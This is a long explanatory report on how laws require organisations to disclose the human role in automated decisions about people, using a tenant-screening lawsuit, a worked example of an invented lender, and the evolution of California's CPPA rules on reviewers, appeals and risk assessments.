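# Disclosing human involvement in automated decisions: who is responsible, what reviewers must understand, and what is required when no human takes part

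## Automated decisions, human reviewers and the documents that describe them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores, rankings and recommendations that other people act on. Banks use it to approve loans, employers to sort job applicants, landlords to choose tenants and public agencies to award benefits. American regulators often call the software automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Privacy laws deal mainly with its use in significant decisions, meaning those with serious consequences for a person, such as being refused a job or a home.

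People usually play some part in automated decisions. Regulators increasingly want the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, rather than the company that built it) to describe that part in writing. The description may go in an impact assessment (a written analysis of the system's risks and safeguards) or in a notice to the person whose application is being decided.

Tenant screening is an everyday example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) estimated that a majority of landlords use screening reports, and Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, said the share could be as high as 90 percent. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo, a tenant in Windham, Connecticut, asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He had suffered a brain injury in an accident the year before. The property manager, WinnResidential,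 ran his details through CrimSAFE, a program that searches criminal records, and turned him down. This account comes from *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the lawsuit that followed.

### Where a person can stand

People first take part when they design a system and set its thresholds. CoreLogic, the company behind CrimSAFE, sorted records from more than 800 jurisdictions into categories of offence and built the filters. WinnResidential chose which offences counted, whether a charge without a conviction counted, and how far back to look, up to a limit of 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. Mikhail's record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and it came up only because WinnResidential had set the program to flag such charges.

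A person can also review the output before it takes effect. CrimSAFE returned the words "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant. The on-site leasing agent could not do this because WinnResidential had hidden the full report from on-site staff. Its executives worried that leasing commissions would sway those employees. Higher-level managers had access to the details, but the agent told Arroyo only that the company had denied the application.

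Reconsideration comes later, when somebody complains. Arroyo did not learn about the shoplifting charge until December 2016, and by April 2017 she had had it withdrawn. Meanwhile, she filed a discrimination complaint with a state commission, which held a hearing that June. Ten days later, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, about fourteen months after refusing him.

Finally, a decision may involve no human at all. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a lettings platform that analyses a person's letting history, ratings from past landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and allows or blocks the lease by itself.

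Engineers and policy writers have their own terms for these positions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Aggregate review can handle high volume, but reviewers notice harm to an individual late. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the positions by their causal role. No decision can be issued without an act by the human in the loop, whereas an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. On this account, a clerk who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but is not overseeing the decisions.

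The positions also carry different legal weight. Under the ICO's draft, human involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system does not count, because the designer finishes before there are any real applicants. Spot checks do not count either, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The draft does allow for simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, a human has made the decision and the till only applies it. A criminal-record filter would fall awkwardly between the card example and the lettings platform, because the landlord writes the rule, as the shop does, but the software has to classify the applicant's history to apply it.

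### Deciding and recommending

Most tenant screening tools produce a risk score, a traffic-light rating or a list of concerns, and the landlord decides what to do next, according to *Tenant Application Screening*, guidance from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). The output is therefore formally a recommendation. How much the landlord actually decides depends on what else the landlord can see, and *Digital Denials*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), found that in some cases the landlord receives only the score or recommendation.

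The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows the term "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to describe human decisions that follow a system's suggestions. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS says that when staff rely that heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating on its own and supervise it accordingly.

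The boundary matters because many laws impose duties only when no human meaningfully decides, a test that comes from the "solely automated" wording of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision is also significant, the organisation must inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These four duties do not apply when a reviewer is meaningfully involved.

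California's rules have a similar structure. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* explains that they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. A business "substantially replaces" it by using the output without human involvement, a term the rules define. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead covers technology that a deployer uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision (its name for a significant one), so the act can cover a system that only makes a recommendation. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews, although a deployer whose staff judge every case independently might argue that the system has no material influence.

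A deployer can therefore often benefit from describing its tool as decision support. The ICO saw the effect when it questioned employers about recruitment software. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, the ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement*, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated ones. In one case study, a manager had each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager read the answers of the green candidates and some of the amber ones, but only glanced at those of the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated. A single hiring round can therefore contain human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others, a difference that a general description of the process would miss.

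Suppliers also have an interest in saying that a human makes the final decision. When SafeRent, a tenant-scoring company, was sued for discrimination in Massachusetts, its lawyers argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final choice (Fortune, 2024). The judge declined to dismiss the claims on that ground. SafeRent later settled and agreed to stop issuing "approve" or "decline" recommendations for applicants with housing vouchers unless civil rights experts had validated its scoring model for fairness (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*).

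CoreLogic had more success with a comparable argument. The Second Circuit held that a company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act without being the landlord, but that WinnResidential, not CoreLogic, had caused the denial. Arroyo's lawyers tried the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased adviser can share the blame when the formal decision-maker is only a conduit. The judges rejected it because the screening policies were WinnResidential's own. The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, because the SafeRent ruling came before any trial and concerned a score from the company's own model, whereas CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial about a filter that the landlord had configured.

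### Four audiences

What a deployer should disclose about its reviewers depends on who will read the disclosure. A single set of California rules includes two of the four arrangements. According to the *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, businesses must regularly submit information about their risk assessments (California's term for impact assessments) to the state's privacy agency, and must hand over the completed reports when the agency or the attorney general demands them.

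The completed report is usually an internal document. Its first readers are company staff, who can still change the design, add a reviewer or drop the project. This fits the purpose of the underlying statute, which is "restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The company can be more candid in the report than in public, describing the system's logic in detail and naming the people in charge. Once a regulator demands the report, investigators can compare its account of human review with logs and interviews.

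A routine filing gives the regulator less information than a full report, but every covered business must submit one. Officials can use these filings to see which businesses are doing what and to decide where to look more closely. They can still request the full report from a business that has filed.

Affected people can be notified before and after a decision. Notice beforehand lets them ask questions or, where the law allows, refuse the automated process. An early California draft carried by Law360 would have required businesses to explain in advance how they would use the output, "including the role of any human involvement". Notice afterward gives people a starting point for a challenge. According to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's summary of its act, deployers must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome,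 and the person can then correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. Arroyo's experience shows the value of such a notice. WinnResidential's letter never arrived, and she spent eight months finding out about a charge. She then managed to have it withdrawn, which a regulator reading a filing could not have known to do.

The fourth arrangement is a public register, which is open to anyone. Governments in Canada and the United Kingdom publish assessments of some of their own systems this way. Journalists and researchers can compare agencies and hold them to what they wrote. A register is of limited use to someone who has received a refusal letter, because it describes the system and contains nothing about the individual case.

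### Five questions about the human role

In September 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) presented its board with the *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), which would have required businesses to explain "the degree and details of any human involvement" in their use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The draft's requirements can be summarized as five questions, which can also be used to compare other laws.

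1. **Who is responsible, and for what?** In the Arroyo case the candidates were the executives who chose the filter, the agent who delivered the refusal and the supplier.
2. **What must reviewers understand?** They need some grasp of the data, the logic and the output. They also need to see them: no amount of training would have helped an agent whose screen showed only that a record existed.
3. **Can reviewers override the outcome?** Formal authority may not be enough. The EDPS describes a Polish system, in use from 2014 to 2019, that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.
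4. **Do their corrections change the system?** The draft's word for this is "calibrate". Having let Mikhail move in, WinnResidential could have stopped counting pending charges against later applicants, or it could have left the filter alone and waited for the next complaint.
5. **What protects people when nobody reviews the output?** Under the draft a business with no human involvement would have had to explain why, and which safeguards it had put in place instead.

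The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers many of the same points. It has entries for documented roles, training on known failures, a task description that explicitly gives the reviewer power to override, and the use of feedback in retraining.

Regulators give two main reasons for wanting a human in the process and a record of what that human does. One is accountability. When Arroyo complained, WinnResidential denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, while CoreLogic maintained that WinnResidential made the decision. A written statement of who was responsible, made in advance, would have made it harder for each company to shift responsibility to the other. The other reason is that people may catch errors, such as biased outputs and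 misclassified cases. Someone who had the full report would at least have seen that Mikhail had a pending charge and no conviction for it.

Both reasons assume that the reviewer actually reviews the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" as a reassurance that developers offer too readily, and quotes the scholar Ben Green's objection that it rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) lists landlords' automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among the reasons why screening shuts people of colour out of rental housing. The EDPS also warns against treating oversight as a "silver bullet", and its checklist therefore goes beyond the reviewer's name and job description. It has institutions record how often reviewers override the system,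 cap the number of cases per shift, and plant false anomalies to test whether reviewers notice them.

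## California's 2023 draft: six questions about the human role

The five questions about the human role condense a list of six in the CPPA's September 2023 draft. The agency kept the six almost word for word in a December draft but removed them in March 2024, before formal rulemaking began, and they never became law. They are still useful because they split a claim such as "our staff review the denials" into smaller claims that an outsider could check.

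They appeared in section 7153(a)(8), among the extra items that a business would have had to put in its risk assessment if it used ADMT for certain purposes. The business had to:

- (A) identify who at the business was responsible for its use of the technology, and for what;
- (B) describe the human's qualifications, if any, to understand that use, including the personal information, the logic and the outputs;
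- (C) explain whether and how the human evaluated if the information, logic and outputs were appropriate for the proposed use;
- (D) explain whether the human had authority to influence whether or how the business used the outputs, and how they exercised it;
- (E) explain whether and how the business used that influence to calibrate the technology, or its own use of the technology;
- (F) if no human was involved, explain why not, and which safeguards addressed the resulting risks to privacy.

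The six shrink to five if (B) and (C), which both concern the reviewer's understanding, count as one.

The list did not require a business to employ a reviewer, and a company could truthfully answer that its reviewers had no qualifications or authority. Such an answer could still matter, because elsewhere the draft barred the business from going ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Employees who contributed to the assessment had to disclose all necessary facts and could not misrepresent any. A change in the human role could also require the business to update the assessment. Board members wanted it to be a "living document", according to Workforce Bulletin's *California Privacy Protection Agency Public Board Meeting Sheds Light*, a law firm's account of the September meeting.

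### An invented lender fills in the form

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications for personal loans each month. It buys a credit score from a supplier, and its program approves anyone who scores 620 or more. In a typical month the program refuses 800 people. Before the letters go out, two underwriters review 300 of these refusals, picked at random, and overturn 24, of which 18 involve applicants with short credit histories. The other 500 refusals go out without review.

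A real lender might have had less to disclose, because California's privacy statute exempts information that certain federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting already cover. CPPA staff later wrote those exemptions into the definition of a significant decision, as they explained in *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024). The example would work in much the same way for a landlord or an employer.

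For (A), on responsibility, the lender could name its head of consumer credit, who chose the 620 cut-off and can suspend the program, and its underwriting manager, who is responsible for the two reviewers. It could add that the supplier maintains the score and that nobody at the lender can inspect the formula. An evasive lender would write that a governance committee oversees the responsible use of AI. An investigator could not tell whom to interview, and after a wrong refusal each committee member could blame the others. Naming only the supplier would not have been enough either, because the draft called for somebody at the business.

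The draft was less clear about whose qualifications belonged under (B). It referred to "the human" from that point on without saying whether this meant the responsible executive or the person reading the files, who are different people at the lender. A company that wanted to look good could describe the doctorate held by its chief data scientist, even if that person never reads an application.

In a useful answer, the lender would explain separately what its underwriters understand about the data, the logic and the outputs. For example, both underwriters can read a credit report, and they know roughly what a score of 620 means because they know what share of past borrowers with that score failed to repay. They don't know how the supplier weighs the factors in the score, but they learned in a half-day course that it is less reliable for people who have had credit for under two years. A reader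 could then compare this gap in their knowledge with the overrides, which would be impossible if the lender wrote only that all reviewers receive comprehensive training.

(C) covers what underwriters actually do, since those who are able to evaluate a denial may still not do it. The lender could write that they open the full credit report, compare it with the application, look for debts that belong to someone else, and spend about 15 minutes on each file. At that pace, 300 files take 75 hours a month, or 37.5 hours per underwriter. An investigator could check the figure against the software's logs, and the lender would have trouble explaining an average of two minutes. An evasive answer would just repeat the question by saying that underwriters evaluate denials to make sure they are appropriate.

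Question (C) also covered more than individual applications, because it concerned whether the data and logic suited the "proposed use". A score that a supplier built to predict missed credit-card payments may be poor at predicting missed car-loan payments, and two underwriters reading one application at a time would probably not notice. The lender would therefore have to say whether anyone compares the score with repayment on its own loans, and how often.

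A good answer to (D), on authority, states the limits of what the underwriters can do. They can approve a refused applicant for up to $10,000 on their own signature, and need the manager's agreement above that. They cannot reverse an approval or switch the program off. They used their power in 24 of 300 cases, or 8 percent. Saying only that underwriters have full authority to override the system at any time would be evasive, even if true, because an override might require a written justification and a second signature, while agreeing with the program took one click. The draft called for an explanation of how people exercised their authority but not for a count, so a lender could arguably have complied without mentioning the 24 cases.

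### Calibration through human influence

Question (E) concerned what happens after the 24 overrides. If the lender approves those applicants and changes nothing else, the program will refuse similar people next month, and the 500 applicants whose files nobody reads will not benefit from what the underwriters noticed. Calibration through human influence means using the corrections to adjust the system or the way the business uses its output. The draft did not define "calibrate", but it covered both kinds of adjustment. This matters for a company that buys its score, which usually cannot change the formula but can always change the cut-off.

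The lender first has to work out whether there is a pattern. Three quarters of the overrides concern short credit histories, but that means little until the lender counts how many of the 300 reviewed applicants had short histories. Depending on that count, the lender could reach opposite conclusions.

| | Denials reviewed | Overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If short histories are common** | | | |
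| Short credit history | 225 | 18 | 8% |
| Longer credit history | 75 | 6 | 8% |
| **If short histories are uncommon** | | | |
| Short credit history | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Longer credit history | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |

If 225 of the applicants had short histories, the underwriters disagreed with the program equally often in both groups, and there is nothing about short histories to correct. If only 60 did, the underwriters disagreed twelve times as often about those applicants as about the others. At equal rates, about five of the 24 overrides would have involved applicants with short histories. One month is a small sample, but the lender would have good reason to look further.

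In the case with 60, the lender could lower the cut-off for everyone, to 600 for instance, but this would also admit people with long histories, and the underwriters agreed with the program about 234 of those 240. Lowering the cut-off only for short histories makes sense if most of the 18 scored just under 620 and the underwriters upheld few denials in that range. If approved and refused applicants are instead mixed together at every score, no cut-off would separate them, and the sensible response is to send these files to a person.

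The lender has enough staff for that. If a fifth of all denials involve short histories, as in the sample, there are about 160 a month. The underwriters could read all of them and still have time for 140 others. At the same override rate, 48 applicants with short histories would get loans each month, up from 18.

All of this assumes that the underwriters are right, but an override shows only that a person disagreed with the program. Suppose that 30 of the 60 applicants were recent graduates and 30 were recent immigrants, and that the underwriters approved 15 of the graduates and three of the immigrants. The graduates may have had better prospects, or the underwriters, who were once graduates with short credit histories themselves, may have found them easier to trust. The total of 18 approvals can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

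The choice of correction affects how far such a bias spreads. If the supplier retrained the score on the underwriters' decisions, the score could reflect their preference, and the program would then apply that preference to all 2,000 applicants. Sending every applicant with a short history to the same two people would yield about 40 approvals for graduates and eight for immigrants. A single lower cut-off for everyone with a short history would at least apply the same rule to both groups. But it might have other problems, because length of credit history is related to age, and the September draft listed discrimination through "proxies" for protected classes among the harms to consider.

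The corrections are also one-sided. The underwriters see only denials, so they can loosen the lender's standards but not tighten them. They learn nothing about the 1,200 applicants the program approved, some of whom will not repay.

The lender needs repayment records to find out who was right. Engineers call a score calibrated when its predictions match what happens, so that about one in ten people with a predicted 10 percent risk of default actually default. The lender can track the 24 borrowers' repayments and compare them with those of people who scored just above 620. It can't do this for the 276 applicants whose refusals the underwriters upheld, because those applicants never got loans. Lending to a few of them at random would provide some of the missing records, but some of the loans would go bad. Having both underwriters read the same 50 files, without names or addresses, would be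 cheaper and would at least show whether they agree.

A good answer to (E) would therefore report the pattern, what the lender changed and how it checked the result. A lender that had changed nothing could also give a good answer by saying so and explaining why. An evasive answer would say that reviewer feedback supports continuous improvement, which a company could write without looking at any files. Even an honest company could only describe a plan in its first assessment of a new system, because it had to complete the assessment before processing began, when there were no overrides to count. For processing already under way, staff provisionally suggested a deadline of 24 months after the rules took effect.

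### The same lender with no reviewers

If the lender had no underwriters and all 800 refusals went straight to the applicants, questions (B) to (E) would not apply. The lender would still have to answer (A), and would also have to answer (F).

The real reason may be cost. Reading 800 files at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job, and the lender may not earn enough on small loans to pay for it. An evasive lender would write that its model is more consistent than a person, which may be true, but a consistent model repeats the same mistake for every applicant with a short credit history.

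The safeguards should address the errors a reviewer would have caught. Because the score is weak for applicants with short histories, the program could request their rent and bank records instead of refusing them outright. The lender could show applicants the data behind a refusal and score them again after they corrected it. It could also compare refusal rates between groups each month, and suspend the cut-off whenever the supplier changed the formula.

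These measures would not show the lender how often a careful reader would disagree with the program. At the override rate in the example, a full review would reverse 64 of the 800 refusals. An outside underwriter could estimate this rate by reading a sample of old files every quarter, but the estimate would come too late for most of the affected applicants.

Because (F) referred to "risks to consumers' privacy", a lender could have answered only that it encrypts its data. Encryption protects applicants from hackers but does not help someone whom the program wrongly refuses. A regulator could have objected to that answer, because the draft's own list of negative impacts on privacy also included economic harm and discrimination.

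A lender might also have avoided (F) altogether, because the draft did not define human involvement. Somebody always chooses the cut-off, so the lender could have claimed that its head of credit was involved in every decision by having set it at 620.

### From required answers to an optional safeguard

In December 2023, a board subcommittee put forward the CPPA's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), which moved the questions to section 7153(a)(3) and changed their introduction. The September introduction had covered the "degree and details" of any human involvement. The new one covered "the need for human involvement" as well as its role and degree, and questions (A) to (F) were almost unchanged. On a natural reading, the lender would have had to justify its arrangement as well as describe it, explaining why reviewing 300 denials was enough and why the other 500 applicants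 did not need a reviewer. A company could also have used the new wording to argue that it needed no reviewers at all.

A marked-up comparison from the CPPA shows that the subcommittee also changed the section's scope, tying it to a list of uses in the risk-assessment rules. Besides significant decisions, the list covered profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and profiling for behavioural advertising. Nobody reviews each advertisement before a website displays it, so advertisers would nearly always have had to answer (F).

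The December text also dropped human involvement from the list of changes that could require an updated assessment. Anything that weakened a safeguard counted as a material change, so a lender that dismissed its underwriters might still have had to update its assessment, but it would have had to work this out for itself.

Staff removed the six questions in March 2024. The CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) listed human involvement in section 7152(a)(6)(A)(iv), among safeguards, such as encryption, that a business "may consider". The business could evaluate the need for human involvement, then adopt policies, procedures and training to provide whatever involvement it found necessary.

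Businesses still had to identify the technology's logic, its output and how they would use the output. They also had to state whether they had evaluated the technology to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate, and which policies, procedures and training supported this. The assessment had to name the people who approved it, including whoever decided to start the processing. The lender could have met all these requirements by describing its tests of the score and naming its head of credit. It would not have had to say whether the underwriters could overrule the program, or that they had done so 24 times.

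The human role also appeared elsewhere in the package, including in the pre-use notice, according to the CPPA's slides, *Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2024). A business would not have to offer an opt-out from automated significant decisions if it let people appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the outcome. Parts of (B) and (D), which had been matters to disclose, became conditions for this exemption. The lender's existing arrangement would not have met them, because its underwriters read a random 300 files, and all 800 refused applicants would need to be able to appeal. As staff described them, neither the notice nor the appeal involved calibration.

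### Why staff removed the questions

Staff gave no specific reason for deleting the six questions. Their slide on changes to the content of risk assessments listed three clarifications but not the deletion. At the board meeting on March 8, 2024, Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, said the whole revision was meant to streamline the draft, make it easier to read, and respond to board members. According to the CPPA transcript, board members had made some suggestions in public in December and others in individual conversations with staff, so the reason may lie in an unrecorded conversation. Neelofer Shaikh, a staff attorney, said the new accuracy and discrimination items were "intended to be high level and flexible" so that businesses could apply them in many settings. A list of six specific questions fits poorly with that aim, so simplification is the most likely explanation, though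 this is an inference.

Mintz's *Further Updates to the CPPA Proposed Regulations* (2024), a law firm's report of the meeting, says board members disagreed about the scope of the rules and the timing of the next step. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had campaigned for the state's privacy law, argued that the definition of ADMT was so broad that it would cover "all software" and force every covered business to do a risk assessment. He preferred Colorado's approach. As he understood it, people there could not opt out when a human reviewed the output and used it as one input to the decision.

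Vinhcent Le, a lawyer on the board, had the opposite concern. The March definition covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, and he feared that companies would deny that theirs did. He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if people's decisions matched the output about four fifths of the time, this could signal substantial facilitation. The invented lender's underwriters agreed with the program in 276 of 300 cases, or 92 percent, which is well above that threshold. Le also thought that the human-appeal exception went too far, though he was willing to send the draft out for comment. The chair, Jennifer Urban, was also sceptical of some of the new exceptions but wanted to hear the public's views on the whole package.

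Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, told the board that the agency had received two or three thousand pages of comments in earlier rounds, about 90 percent of them from lobby groups, many representing industry and some representing advocates. That does not connect either side to the deletion. Later business objections cannot explain it either. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its legal authority and that its rules conflicted with existing rights and exemptions, but it was commenting on a text from November 2024, eight months after staff had removed the questions.

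A business could reasonably have argued that the questions added paperwork to an assessment that already covered logic, outputs and safeguards, and that they suited loan files much better than advertising. Many companies would have copied the same vague paragraph into every assessment. Workforce Bulletin's *California Privacy Protection Agency Grapples with Cybersecurity Audit, Risk Assessment* lists the administrative burden among the interests the board was trying to balance in December. A company can test its model thoroughly and still give its underwriters two minutes per file, so a consumer advocate could just as reasonably have objected that the deletion removed the only part of the assessment that would have shown whether reviewers had the knowledge and power to correct a mistake.

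The advocate's argument is stronger for decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs, while businesses' argument is stronger for advertising. The March draft removed the questions for all uses, though the agency could have kept them for significant decisions and dropped them for everything else.

The board voted three to two to move the package forward, with Urban, Le and Jeffrey Worthe in favour and Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre against, as IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward* reports. The vote only allowed staff to begin the paperwork for a formal rulemaking, according to Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision-Making Regulations* (2024). The text that went forward no longer contained the six questions, and in the rules California finally adopted, human involvement mainly determines which systems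 are covered.

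## California's adopted rules: when human review takes a decision outside them

The rules that the CPPA adopted in July 2025 reverse the approach of the 2023 draft, which would have had businesses describe their human reviewers. A business now decides whether its reviewers do enough to count as "human involvement". If they do, the business doesn't have to give the people it makes decisions about a notice, an opt-out or an explanation under the ADMT rules. Those duties apply to businesses whose reviewers do too little or that have no reviewers.

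### Three conditions for a reviewer

Under section 7001(e), software that handles personal information counts as ADMT if it replaces people's decisions or substantially replaces them, which means that a business decides on the basis of the output "without human involvement". Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, list what a reviewer must do for human involvement to exist:

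- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have authority to make the decision or change it.

The knowledge condition is narrower than the 2023 draft's question about qualifications, which also mentioned the personal information and the logic. The hypothetical lender's underwriters would meet the condition because they can interpret a score of 620, even though they don't know how the supplier calculates it. Some commenters wanted reviewers to have a thorough description of the system's logic from its developer, according to *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the CPPA's replies to comments from May and June 2025. The agency did not add this requirement.

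Businesses objected most to the analysis condition. Some feared that a reviewer could never review all the "relevant" information, and proposed changing the word to "necessary". They also wanted the test to depend on whether reviewers were equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, rather than on whether they reviewed every result. The agency kept its wording but said that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. It also told advocates that analysing an output includes giving it the necessary time and resources. The agency set no minimum time, but an underwriter who spends 15 minutes comparing a credit report with an application would probably pass, and one who clicks through a file in ten seconds would not.

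Authority to change a decision is not enough if the reviewer cannot see the relevant information. Even if WinnResidential had let its leasing agent reverse refusals, the agent could not have analysed a criminal record that the company had hidden from on-site staff. The lender's underwriters need their manager's agreement for loans above $10,000, so the manager may be the person who has to meet the conditions for those loans. A manager who signs without opening the file would not meet them.

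The test does not require a particular override rate or include anything like the four-fifths rule of thumb that Vinhcent Le suggested to the board. Underwriters who agree with the program in 92 percent of cases can still qualify, as could someone who agreed every time after a proper analysis. A business also does not have to use its reviewers' corrections to adjust the system.

### Applying the test to the lender

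The ADMT duties apply only to significant decisions, which the rules define as those that result in the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. That wording covers approvals as well as refusals. The lender's underwriters review 300 of its 800 monthly refusals, so the other 500 refusals and the 1,200 automatic approvals are made without human involvement. Even if the underwriters reviewed every refusal, the lender would still be using ADMT for the approvals.

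The lender also cannot limit its notices to the applicants whose files nobody reads. It has to give notice before or when it collects the information for the program, but it picks the 300 files only after the program has refused the applicants. In practice it would have to notify all 2,000. An employer that gives every application to a qualified reviewer avoids this problem.

A business can also become subject to the rules without changing its software. If an employer doubled its reviewers' caseload so that they had time only to glance at each application, the reviewers would no longer meet the analysis condition and the software would become ADMT. The employer would then have to give notices and conduct a risk assessment, even though its supplier contract and the reviewers' job descriptions had not changed.

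The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and stated that advertising is not a significant decision. It also dropped the cross-references to the privacy statute's exemptions for certain data because it considered the cross-references unnecessary. The exemptions remain in the statute, so a real lender might still escape many of these duties. Calculators, databases and spreadsheets are not ADMT if they do not replace human decisionmaking. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that this condition stops businesses from avoiding the rules by using a spreadsheet to make the decision.

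### What a business still has to write down

A business that uses ADMT for significant decisions has to prepare several documents, but they contain little about the people in the process.

| Document | Who sees it | What it must say about human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment report | Company staff, and the agency or attorney general on request | No description of reviewers; names of people who supplied information, reviewed the assessment or approved it |
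| Yearly submission | The agency | Nothing |
| Pre-use notice | People whose information the business plans to process with ADMT | How to appeal to a human, if the business relies on that exception; other human roles are optional |
| Answer to an access request | The person who asks | Nothing compulsory; the business may describe a human's role |

In the risk assessment, the business has to explain what part the output will play in its significant decisions. Earlier drafts included items on the technology's logic and output, and the CPPA does not list the deletion of either among the final changes. The business must still consider negative impacts and benefits, but it no longer has to document them in the report. The report must also record the safeguards, though the business no longer has to identify how each one addresses an impact. An investigator could therefore read that the lender tests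 its score every quarter without learning which risk the test is for.

The March 2024 draft gave examples of safeguards that a business could consider, including evaluating the need for human involvement. The agency deleted this example because the new definition excludes uses with human involvement. That explanation is weak, since businesses without a reviewer are the ones that most need to consider adding one. The list is only illustrative, so a business can still consider a reviewer, but nothing in the list would prompt it to. The remaining examples include policies, procedures and training to ensure that the technology works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

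The business must name the people who supplied information for the assessment or who reviewed or approved it, except for lawyers who gave legal advice. At least one approver must have authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead. The lender could name its head of credit, as it could under the March 2024 draft. It must also include in the assessment process employees whose duties involve the processing, who could include the underwriters. The underwriters might explain that the score is less reliable for people with short credit histories, but the report would not have to record whether they can overrule the score.

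The pre-use notice must explain in plain language how the technology processes personal information, what type of output it produces and how the business uses that output. It may also say whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and describe any human role that doesn't qualify as "human involvement". The wording quoted by Francis and Gluck is awkward, and a cautious lawyer might read it as requiring a description of the human role, but the CPPA says the explanation "may include" one. The early draft carried by Law360 would have required the notice to include it.

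Unless an exception to the opt-out applies, the notice must explain how the business will make the decision if someone opts out. This alternative process will usually involve a person. For example, a lender might write that an underwriter reads the full application. An applicant who goes through the automated process may therefore learn more about what the underwriter would have done than about anyone who looks at their file.

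After a decision, a person can make an access request. The business must then explain the technology's purpose, the outcome, and enough of the logic for the person to understand how the technology processed their information. It must also explain how it used the output, and here too it may mention a human's role. It can withhold trade secrets and certain information about security, fraud prevention and safety. If it used the technology on the same person more than four times in a year, it can give an aggregate answer, such as the parameters that affected the outputs on average.

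Someone who has just been refused has to know to ask for all this, because the agency deleted a requirement to notify consumers again after an adverse decision. It reasoned that they would already have received the pre-use notice. That notice is a poor substitute, because applicants rarely study the decision process before they have a decision to dispute.

A business that fully automates its decisions must provide the same documents. Question (F) of the 2023 draft would have required it to explain why no human is involved, but the adopted rules do not. They treat safeguards as a general part of the risk assessment.

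### Appealing to a human

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision normally has to let people opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop using the technology on their information as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days. The business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer.

The appeal reviewer must meet nearly the same conditions as a reviewer whose involvement takes a decision outside the rules. According to the CPPA, the appeal reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider what the person appealing sends in support. The business must clearly describe how to appeal and confirm receipt of an appeal within 10 business days, according to the National Law Review. The agency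 removed the word "qualified" from its description of the reviewer because it had spelled out the qualifications. Francis and Gluck still see open questions about how a business can show that its process is good enough, including how much authority the reviewer must have.

The ADMT rules don't apply to a lending decision if an underwriter properly analyses the application before the lender decides. If the underwriter does the same analysis only on appeal, the lender doesn't have to offer the opt-out, but must still provide the notice, respond to access requests and carry out the risk assessment.

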